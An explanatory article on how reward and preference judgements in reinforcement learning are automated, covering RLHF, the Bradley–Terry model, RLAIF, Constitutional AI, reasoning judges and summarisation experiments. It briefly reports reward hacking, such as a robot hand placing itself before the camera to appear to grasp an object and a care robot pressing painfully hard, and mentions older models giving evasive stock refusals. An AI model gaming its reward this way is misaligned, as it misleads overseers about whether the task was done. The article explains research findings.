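# Limits of automating reward and preference judgements without human labour

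## What is a reward judgement, and where do people come in?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The program being trained is called the policy, and it may control a robot or write text. For each situation, it gives a probability to each possible action. A reward judgement is the assessment on which the reward is based, for example that one answer is better than another or that a robot has finished its task. These judgements can come from people, a formula or another AI system.

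For some tasks, a formula can calculate the reward without a person judging each attempt. A chess program can receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The reward can be calculated from the thermometer reading alone. At first the policy turns the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and leave it off when the room is warm, because doing so brings more reward.

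### Tasks with no obvious formula

No instrument directly measures most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function would capture whether the table is clean. A designer can write a rough approximation, but training then pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest on it, which may not be what the designer intended. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its measured reward without doing the intended task any better.

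Even walking is hard to define with a reward formula. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, examined HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a human-shaped robot that comes with hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine scored above 75% on those rewards, and two raters found all nine unnatural. Both raters were among the paper's authors, so their judgements are limited evidence. But the researchers also scripted two controllers by hand, and these scored about as well by hopping while facing backward and by rocking in place. Those scores show, without relying on the raters, that the formulas describe walking and crawling poorly.

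Text has the same problem, so in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained summarisers on human comparisons instead of a standard automatic metric.

### The backflip

Christiano's team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train a policy on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily define or demonstrate it. Their best-known example is a backflip. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), calls it "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

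The robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg in a physics simulator. It starts by moving at random. The software shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. The person picks the clip that looks more like a backflip, marks a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It takes in what the robot senses and does at each instant and outputs a number. Fitting the model to the comparisons raises the total of these numbers for clips the person chose and lowers it for clips the person passed over. The policy trains on the numbers just as it would on a formula. As the policy improves, it produces new behaviour, and the software draws new pairs from it for the person to compare.

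To choose which pairs people compare, the software trains several reward models, usually three, on different samples of the comparisons and picks the pairs on which the models' predictions disagree most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

Training the backflip took 900 queries and less than an hour of human time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each query showed a pair of 1.5-second clips, so the person saw 45 minutes of footage, roughly one per cent of what the robot did, and the reward model scored the rest. This makes the method practical, because a person could not score every moment of a training run that lasts hundreds or thousands of simulated hours.

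It helps to keep asking for comparisons throughout training because a reward model that has seen only early, clumsy behaviour captures only part of the goal, and a policy that maximises that part can behave strangely. When the team instead collected all the comparisons at the start, some policies in the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies.

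A backflip has no official score, so the team also tested the method on tasks that do have one, hiding it from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the policy close to the results of ordinary training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more uneven. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policy still could not clear the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The team also had a program answer the queries by looking up the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the robotics task. On the Ant task, though, human answers were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that was standing upright. The program is a kind of automatic judge, but it only works on tasks where somebody has already written a formula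 for the reward.

OpenAI staff did write a reward formula for the backflip, which took them two hours. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height, the power in its joints and its backward speed. The robot flipped, though in their view a lot less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons. This is weak evidence about quality, because the people who built the comparison method were judging one video against another. But it does show that the "hard to specify" backflip could be specified with some effort, and later systems have a language model write such formulas.

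### From comparisons to numbers

A comparison records only which clip won, while the policy needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

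In the backflip experiment, r(A) is the sum of the reward model's outputs over clip A. If the two clips have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that A is preferred. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 1/1.37, which is 73%. If it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, converting a gap in points into a chance of winning.

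Training uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores from known choices. For each comparison, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B. In the second case, the update moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Over hundreds of comparisons, the scores settle where the total penalty is smallest.

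Only the differences between scores have meaning in this scheme. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. A reward of 4 is therefore good or bad only relative to another reward.

The formula also assumes that human error fades as the gap widens, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random, which lowers the 73% above to about 71% and caps the prediction at 95%. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, drop the noise when a language model does the comparing. They assume that the language model always picks the option with the higher score, on the grounds that Bradley–Terry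 is a model of human behaviour.

Asking people for scores directly would avoid all this, but Christiano's team found that people compare more consistently than they score. Comparisons also made better training data on the robotics tasks, even when the scores came from a program that made no mistakes. The team attributes this to rewards varying so much in size that a network struggles to predict them.

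Chatbots learn by much the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is the situation, the whole response counts as one action, and the reward model gives it one score. Lambert describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate about 10,000 example responses, mostly written by people, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then fitted a reward model to comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts, and used the reward model to train the policy on about 31,000 prompts. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the score as the policy drifts from its starting point, because a policy that drifts far enough tends to produce responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

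### Four kinds of human input

People enter this process at four points.

1. Saying what is wanted. Somebody decided on a backflip. For the standard tasks, where paid contractors did the comparing, the researchers wrote instructions: with Hopper, prefer the robot that moves further to the right, and break ties by height.
2. Supplying examples. The backflip needed none, since the policy began with random movement. InstructGPT needed about 10,000.
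3. Judging outputs during training. These are the 900 comparisons. Scores and corrections belong here as well; *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts such feedback along nine dimensions, but for present purposes it is all one kind.
4. Checking the result. With no score to consult, the researchers watched the videos and decided that the robot was doing backflips.

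"Without human labour" can mean removing any one of these inputs or all four, and the answer depends on which is meant. OpenAI's hand-written formula removed the third kind entirely but required two more hours of the first. Similarly, in the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a person writes a document that sets out the aims, say for pandemic lockdown rules or insulin doses, and a language model does all the comparing. When the researchers instead asked a language model to turn a description straight into a reward function, the result was often no closer to the true reward than with no description, even when the description was extremely detailed. The comparisons helped, but to find that out the researchers needed a true reward to check against, which is the fourth kind of input.

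The four have also been automated at different rates. According to Lambert in 2026, models now write most of the example responses, and write them better than most human writers could at that scale. The picture is mixed for preference labels, and leading companies still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. People still supply benchmarks and their correct answers.

A judge that is a trained model may have learned to judge from earlier human comparisons, so a training run can use no new human labels and still depend on thousands of old ones. Whether that counts as "without human labour" depends on whether past work is included.

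### Why automate the judging?

The third kind of input, comparisons, has to be collected repeatedly to keep up with the policy as it changes. Christiano and colleagues put 5,000 Atari comparisons at about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, which is less than a cent each. The computing cost $25. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label for a language model costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from an AI model costs under one cent. Most of the rise in the price of human labels presumably reflects what people now have to judge. Comparing two clips of a hopping robot takes a few seconds, while comparing two long answers about mathematics or code takes far longer and requires a reader who knows the subject.

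Organising people is also slow. Lambert reports that a typical contract for preference data runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and that a small one costs about $500,000. Buyers often have to throw out much of the early data. Labels work best on outputs from the current model or a closely related one, so a late batch may cover outputs from a model that the team has already replaced.

People also judge some outputs badly. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only looked like it was grasping it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people see depth. Some quantities, such as force, do not show up on video at all. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one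 point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Across the study, raters' judgements of whether a task was complete correlated strongly with the benchmark score for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but weakly for care tasks (0.36) and for the human-shaped robot (0.26). Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of that gap, since a robot can earn its walking reward by hopping backward.

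Cost and delay are reasons to replace the person with almost any competent machine. But if the problem is poor visibility, a vision model that watches the same video will probably miss the same things. The researchers suggest giving an automatic judge the measurements that the video leaves out, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed.

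## How does a language model give feedback in place of a person?

The most direct way to replace the people who compare outputs is to have a language model compare them instead. The rest of RLHF can stay the same, with the choices training a reward model and the reward model's scores training the policy. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure step by step and reports tests of it at Google on summaries and chatbot dialogue. The main judge was PaLM 2 Large, a language model that could follow instructions but had no special training in judging. The policy was PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model from the same family.

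### Labelling a pair of responses

The judge model receives a prompt that opens with instructions. These are either a simple request to pick the better response or detailed criteria like those human raters usually get. A few worked examples may follow, each with two responses and the correct choice. The prompt then gives the conversation and the two candidate responses, and ends with an unfinished line such as "Preferred Response=" for the model to complete.

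A language model can judge two responses without writing a sentence. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a digit), and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software reads the probabilities of "1" and "2", which stand for the first and second response, and ignores the rest. If these two probabilities are 0.56 and 0.24, the software divides each by their sum, 0.80, and gets 0.70 for the first response and 0.30 for the second.

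The order of the responses can affect the judge's choice, so the software runs the comparison again with the order reversed. Suppose response A gets 0.70 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. The final label is the average, 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. If the judge favours whichever response comes first, this raised A's score in one order and lowered it in the other, so averaging removes most of the effect.

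Lee and colleagues also tried asking the judge to explain which response was better before it chose. The software adds the explanation to the prompt and then reads the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. On helpful dialogue, this raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 67.8% to 69.1%. Two worked examples raised agreement on harmless dialogue from 69.4% to 72.1% but lowered it slightly on helpful dialogue. The differences are small, and each rests on a few thousand comparisons.

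For each task, the team then used the prompt whose AI labels best matched the human labels. So the AI-feedback policy was trained without human preference labels, but the team had used earlier human labels to help choose the prompt's wording.

### Training on the labels

A person's choice tells the reward model only that A won. The judge's label of 0.60 also tells it that the two responses were close. Lee and colleagues keep this information by training the reward model on the fraction itself, which they call a soft label. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to A winning, the penalty for this pair is:

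−0.60 × ln(p) − 0.40 × ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest when p is exactly 0.60, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means A's score is about 0.41 higher than B's. If the reward model scores A one point higher, p is 0.73 and the update narrows the gap. With an all-or-nothing label for A, the penalty would keep shrinking as the gap grew, so training would push the scores further apart even if the judge had found A and B close.

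Reinforcement learning then runs as in RLHF. The judge labels each pair before this stage and isn't needed during it, so a developer can use a large, slow model as the judge.

### Scoring responses directly

A reward model trained only on early responses becomes less accurate at scoring new ones as the policy changes, so Christiano's team kept asking people for new comparisons. An AI judge could also supply new labels during training, but labelling new pairs and retraining the reward model take time.

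Direct RLAIF leaves out the reward model. During training, the software shows the judge each new response and asks for a score from 1 to 10, where 10 is perfect. It reads the probabilities of all ten scores and takes their weighted average:

s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10

Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.20 to a score of 6, 0.50 to 7 and 0.30 to 8. The average score, s, is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. The software then rescales this average to between −1 and 1. A linear conversion, (s − 5.5) / 4.5, gives a reward of about 0.36. The average carries more information than the most likely score. If a second response also had 7 as its most likely score but averaged 6.8, the policy would still learn that the first was slightly better.

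This system has no component trained only on the policy's early responses, so it doesn't go stale in the same way. The judge can still make mistakes, and the policy now trains directly on them. The method also has to call the judge for every training response, so Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model to save computation.

On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Human evaluators still preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's 66% of the time. The judge had no more knowledge than the starting policy, so training presumably made the policy more consistent at giving the kind of response it already gave some of the time.

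### Constitutional AI

RLAIF began with the narrower aim of making an assistant harmless without any human labels that marked outputs as harmful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced those labels with 16 written principles, called a constitution, and trained the assistant in two stages.

In the first stage, a model corrects its own answers. The team started with an assistant trained solely for helpfulness using human feedback, so it often complied with harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The software then prompts the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and the model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises against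 the idea. The software repeated this critique and revision four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. The team then trained another model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

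In the second stage, RLAIF, the model from the first stage wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model chose between them according to one of the principles. One principle was to choose the response that was less harmful and that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities the separate model assigned to the two options became a soft label, as in Lee's later procedure.

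Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when the judge was asked to reason first, it gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The team therefore limited every label to between 40% and 60%, so that a judgement of 98% counted as 60%.

People still supplied a large share of the labels, because the experiment removed human labels only for harmlessness. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, while a model generated the other 140,335. The helpful assistant that revised its own answers had also learned from human feedback.

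Crowdworkers then talked to the finished models and compared their responses. They rated the constitutional models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and not much less helpful. The constitutional models almost never gave evasive answers. When a request was harmful, they explained what was wrong with it, while the older models often gave a stock refusal.

Part of this advantage probably comes from a change of instructions. The human harmlessness labels were collected when Anthropic asked workers to pick the more harmless response, which rewarded refusals. For the final tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model with human labels had therefore been trained for a different goal from the one in the test. This makes the comparison less fair, but it also shows a practical benefit of the method.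 A developer that changes its mind about evasiveness can rewrite some principles and generate new labels, whereas it would have to collect human labels again.

With too much training, the models became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. The team had to rewrite the principles during the project to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

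### AI labels against human labels

Bai's team changed several things at once, so its results do not isolate the effect of replacing the person with a model. Lee and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on two of Anthropic's public datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Each dataset has more than 40,000 conversations, and each conversation comes with two responses and a record of which one a person chose. They trained one policy on the human choices and another on PaLM 2's choices between the same responses. Three human evaluators then assessed each result.

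| Measure | Starting model (SFT) | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 64% | 78% | 91% |
| Preferred to the starting model for helpfulness | – | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 61% |

When evaluators compared two policies trained to be helpful, one with human feedback and one with AI feedback, they chose the AI-feedback policy 52% of the time, which is not statistically different from an even split. The two kinds of feedback also performed about equally well on summaries. Trained policies tend to write more, and people often favour longer answers, so it matters to adjust results for length. After this adjustment, neither human nor AI feedback produced a meaningful improvement on a third dataset, from Stanford.

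The harmlessness result is the most striking, but evaluators only marked each response as harmless or harmful, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%. The human labels were Anthropic's existing ones, so the experiment shows only that PaLM 2 did better than that particular set. New labels collected with better instructions might have closed some of the gap.

The result for helpfulness is harder to explain, because the policies trained with the two reward models were equally good even though the reward models differed in accuracy. The one trained on human labels predicted new human choices 76.0% of the time, against 67.8% for the one trained on AI labels. A reward model's agreement with people on a fixed set of examples apparently does not determine how well a policy will learn from it.

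### Judges that reason before they score

Much of the work since then has been on judges that write out their assessment. A standard reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, while a generative reward model writes its judgement as text. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) distinguishes judges that answer immediately from judges that reason in writing first. A typical prompt for the second kind, from *JudgeLRM* (2025), instructs the model to think through two answers in detail and then score each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It also instructs the model to "avoid order, length, style or other bias". The answer with the higher score wins.

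To train such a judge, the software gives it a pair of responses whose correct ranking is already known, lets it reason in any way, and rewards it if its verdict is right, so nobody has to write examples of good reasoning. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that this kind of training produced more accurate judgements across a range of subjects. The training still needs a source of known rankings. *J1* (2025) used only synthetic pairs and outperformed the judges it was compared with, while *RRC* (2026) used 40,500 labelled preferences with explanations written by people.

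*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, describes a more elaborate judge. Given a question and some responses, the judge first writes the principles that seem relevant to that question. It then criticises each response against those principles and scores it from 1 to 10. The idea resembles Constitutional AI, except that the model writes new principles for every question.

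The team first trains the judge to imitate its own earlier judgements. They leave out judgements that gave the wrong answer, and also questions the judge got right every time, since it had nothing to learn from those questions. They then train the judge with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 if it gives its highest score to the response known to be best and −1 otherwise.

This generative judge picked the right response 69.9% of the time on average across several benchmarks, against 67.8% for a simpler judge built on the same base model. It scored 67.5% without the step of writing principles. But it did worse than a standard reward model of the same size on questions with a checkable right answer, scoring 59.8% against 66.7%.

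A generative judge can also become more accurate by judging the same responses repeatedly. Each attempt produces different principles and somewhat different scores, so adding up the scores from many attempts can separate two responses that both got a 7 on the first. Adding up 32 attempts raised accuracy from 67.9% to 71.0%, and counting only the better half, as chosen by a second model, raised it to 72.8%. Repeating a standard reward model doesn't help, because it returns the same number every time.

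All these figures measure agreement with an answer key, and a more accurate judge may still train a worse model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested this on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained a large judge to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit, and used it as the reference throughout. They then trained smaller judges on its labels, some that reasoned before answering and some that answered directly, and used each smaller judge to train a policy to write stories.

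The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the judges that answered directly at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy that the reference rated highest had learned from a judge that answered directly. In one test, further training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% but made it less effective for training a policy.

This result has several limitations. No person rated the finished stories, and the reference judge answered directly, so it may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. Another AI judge preferred the direct-answer side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to be conclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not have caused the difference. High ratings did not guarantee variety either, since in one setting 94% of the stories from the direct-answer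 side opened with the same line. Still, the result fits with what Lee and colleagues found for helpfulness, and it suggests that developers should choose a judge by training a policy with it as well as by checking its accuracy.

### AI feedback in developers' own training

Some developers have since reported using generative judges to train models they released. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the developers of the language model Compass Thinker trained a judge with eight billion parameters to reason about a response and compare it with a reference answer, where one exists. The model being trained receives a reward of 1 if the judge finds its response at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

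*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) separates tasks that are easy to verify with simple rules or software tests from tasks that are not. For the harder tasks, DeepSeek no longer trains a standard reward model on large numbers of human labels. Instead, a generative judge scores the responses using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. The judge and the policy are the same model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek trained a set of specialist models with reinforcement learning, then trained the final model to reproduce what more than ten of them had learned.

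This resembles Lee's experiment in which a model scored its own responses, except that DeepSeek's judge keeps learning. DeepSeek says the arrangement gives "highly robust scoring" and needs only a minimal set of varied human annotations. Its description does not give the number of annotations or a comparison with the older method. Using one model for both roles also carries a risk, since the model may misunderstand the same things when it judges as when it answers.

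DeepSeek's account does not show what Anthropic, OpenAI or Google do. It is consistent with Lambert's observation that leading companies still treat human preference labels as a competitive advantage, because a company can need fewer labels than before and still value the ones it has.

DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), focuses instead on automated pipelines that create training tasks with reference solutions and reward signals, then filter them for quality and difficulty. DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and credits essentially all of the improvement to having more tasks, of more kinds, with results that are easier to verify.

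## Can a summariser be trained without human preference labels?

Summarisation suits a test of AI feedback because researchers can compare the results with a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, which used human feedback on the same texts. At the time, the standard automatic measure of a summary was ROUGE, which counts the words and short phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE is a convenient reward because it takes very little computation, but this overlap is a poor guide to quality.

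One post in the collection they used is by someone whose mother is angry that they bought a second-hand computer. Suppose the reference summary is "My mother wants me to return the computer". The summary "My mother wants me to keep the computer" shares seven of its eight words with the reference but has the opposite meaning. "Mum says the PC has to go back" is correct but shares only "the" and "to".

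Stiennon's team asked people to compare summaries instead. The posts came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with their own short summary, marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). For each comparison, a person read a post and two summaries, often from different models, and marked on a nine-point scale which was better and how clearly. The team's criteria were coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The dataset has about 92,000 comparisons.

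The team used the comparisons for RLHF. People preferred the trained policy's summaries to those the Reddit users had written, those from much larger models trained only to imitate human summaries, and those from models trained on ROUGE. The policy also summarised news articles nearly as well as people had, without any training on news.

### Replacing the human choices

Lee and colleagues used the same posts and comparisons to test whether the choices had to come from people. They first trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, producing the SFT model. As in the dialogue experiments, they then used the human choices to train one policy and PaLM 2 Large's choices between the same pairs to train another. Human raters ranked the resulting summaries without knowing which model wrote each one.

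| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Human feedback against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| AI feedback from a judge the size of the policy, against SFT | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring by a judge of that size, against SFT | 74% | 65% |

The difference between 71% and 73% is not statistically significant, and when raters compared the two policies directly they split evenly. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, averaging about 160 characters compared with 132. The length adjustment estimates how often raters would have preferred each policy if the summaries had been equally long, and it removes more than half of both policies' lead over SFT. The extra length can be useful, though. For the post about the computer, the SFT summary mentions only the purchase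 and the angry mother. The human-feedback policy's summary also includes the prices and the mother's rule about spending, which a reader needs to follow the argument.

The result for the smaller judge is surprising because PaLM 2 Extra-Small was not good at judging summaries, agreeing with people on 62.7% of pairs, against 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. When the order of the two summaries was reversed, it picked the same position again 56% of the time. The policy trained on its labels still beat SFT 68% of the time, which is not significantly worse than the 71% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels. Averaging the two orders turns many of the inconsistent choices into near-ties, which presumably limited their effect on training.

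Having the same small judge score summaries directly worked even better: raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model based on that judge. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model, besides going stale, is an imperfect copy of the judge.

The wording of the judge's prompt also mattered. Adding OpenAI's criteria and asking for an explanation raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the resulting policy to one trained with the plain prompt 59% of the time. The test compared only two policies, so it is weak evidence that better agreement produces better summaries. The reward model used to train the less preferred policy actually predicted human choices more accurately (77.9% against 74.2%).

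Combining human and AI labels did not help. A policy trained on both beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% in the same test for a policy trained on human labels alone, and raters had no significant preference between the two policies.

Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They base the AI figure on GPT-4's 2023 prices and two calls per pair, each with about 830 tokens of prompt and 61 of explanation. For the human figure, they apply Google's advertised rate of about 11 cents per 50 words to the 304 words an annotator would have to read. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the labelling or training annotators.

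The team also read the summaries and noticed that the human-feedback policy sometimes made up plausible details, such as giving a writer's age as 20 when the post gave no hint of it. The AI-feedback policy was sometimes less fluent and wrote run-on sentences. Several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post did not ask this. These patterns may be due to chance, since a blind ranking of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence found no significant difference.

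### The human work behind the result

People still contributed to the AI-feedback policy in several ways.

- **Criteria.** The judge's best prompt reused OpenAI's definitions of a good summary. Researchers still use them: a prompt in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) has nearly the same wording.
- **Examples.** Reddit users wrote the summaries that the SFT model imitated. The collection covers about 123,000 posts.
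- **The choice of prompt.** Selecting from eleven prompts took human labels for 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons.
- **The choice of policy.** Training produces many versions of a policy. The team picked four with high rewards, had a language model compare them with SFT, and read about a dozen examples before choosing one. They also wrote a program to strip stray full stops and spaces from the ends of summaries, a habit that may have been reward hacking.
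- **The final test.** Three people rated each set of responses. Across all the tasks in the study, they produced about 18,000 ratings.

The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a developer who already has human-written summaries, and some human labels for choosing a prompt, can leave human choices out of the training itself. It doesn't show that a model could have learned to summarise without the Reddit users' examples, or that the team could have known without raters that the method worked.

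The task was also easy to judge, because the posts were at most 1,024 tokens long and a rater could read a whole post and check every statement in a summary against it. The policy was the smallest PaLM 2 model. Neither condition holds when a large model summarises a legal file or a novel.

### Training on synthetic summaries alone

Later work removed the human-written examples as well. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared how much human and synthetic preference data a fixed budget buys. For the synthetic data, an eight-billion-parameter language model wrote Reddit-style posts and two summaries of each. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority decided the winner. A synthetic comparison cost about two cents, against an estimated $1.30 for a human one, so $100 bought roughly 5,000 synthetic comparisons or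 76 human ones.

The team trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters, first by imitating the winning summaries and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula but needs no separate reward model. In place of the reward model's score, it uses the change in how likely the policy is to write a given summary:

score(A) = β × ln(probability of A now / probability of A at the start)

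Suppose summary A has become twice as likely and summary B half as likely since training began. With β at 0.1, the value the team used, their scores differ by 0.14 and the formula gives a 53% chance that A is preferred to B. If A is in fact the preferred summary, training keeps raising its probability relative to B's.

Another AI judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, then compared each model's summaries of 2,048 real posts with reference summaries from the Reddit data. Models trained on synthetic data did better than those trained on human comparisons at every budget. Llama-3.1-8B beat the references up to 72% of the time with synthetic data, and 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons. Small amounts of human data made Qwen-2.5-7B worse. It won 41% of the time before training, 20% after 230 human comparisons and 53% after 12,000, which would have cost $15,600. Splitting $13,000 between the two kinds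 of data gave Llama a win rate of 52% to 56%, lower than with either kind alone.

The experiment shows that a small model can learn to write summaries that another model rates highly, with no person writing or labelling any of its summarisation data. It does not show that AI judges choose better than people, because the posts and summaries changed along with the labels. When Lee and colleagues changed only the labels, they found no difference. The human comparisons date from 2020, so the models trained on them imitated summaries from much older systems. The AI judge is also a weak measure on this task. Two of the researchers labelled 50 pairs, and the judge agreed with one of them 78% of the time and with the other 66%. The two researchers agreed with each other on only 60%.

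### Checking for errors and omissions

Judging only which summary is better can miss a false statement in a fluent paragraph, so many automatic evaluations check a summary sentence by sentence. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applies this method to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, which three language models wrote for three audiences. For each sentence, a small model trained to recognise whether one text supports another estimates the probability that the trial record supports that sentence. The summary's faithfulness score is the share of its sentences with a probability above 0.5.

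This kind of score doesn't measure what the summary leaves out. A summary that never mentions a drug's side effects can score 1.0 if everything else in it is true. Human annotation can also exclude omissions by design. The guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as faithful even if it omits some or all of the details in the source. Omissions need a separate measure, and researchers have tried several.

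One approach is to list the document's key facts and count how many the summary contains. *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) uses quiz questions instead. An AI reviewer receives a long document, the questions and the summary, and passes the summary only if it contains at least 90% of the facts needed to answer the questions. The summary must also contain no contradictions or invented information and stay under 500 words or a quarter of the document's length.

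*SUMONE* (2026), a system that condenses an AI agent's record of its earlier work, tests whether a model can rebuild hidden parts of the original from the summary. An AI judge scores each rebuilt part twice, for how much of the original it recovered (recall) and how much of the rebuilt text is correct (precision). Averaging the sum of the two over the hidden parts gives a quality score, Q. The easiest way to raise Q would be to copy out nearly everything, so the reward subtracts a charge for length:

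R = Q − λ × (length of the summary / maximum length)

If λ were 0.5, a summary that used the whole allowance would lose 0.5, and one that used a fifth of it would lose 0.1. The method doesn't need human-written reference summaries, but a person still has to choose λ, which determines how much detail is worth keeping.

The accuracy of these measures depends on the models that apply them. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested several on short hotel descriptions and found that the best correlated with human annotations at 0.67. Language models used as judges marked too many errors or too few, depending on the model. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a model to write short profiles of users, the researchers annotated a small sample by hand to refine the judge's prompt. People then checked the judge's scores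 and reasons.

### Training on detailed feedback

Measures like these can also supply the training signal. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, collected summaries by 13 models of 14,000 documents, including news, medical papers, government reports and meetings. They asked AI judges for feedback at different levels of detail. At the simplest level, the judge gave the whole summary one score from 1 to 5. At the most detailed, it checked every sentence and every key fact, and the software calculated three percentages:

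- faithfulness, the share of sentences that the document supports
- completeness, the share of key facts that the summary includes
- conciseness, the share of sentences that contain a key fact

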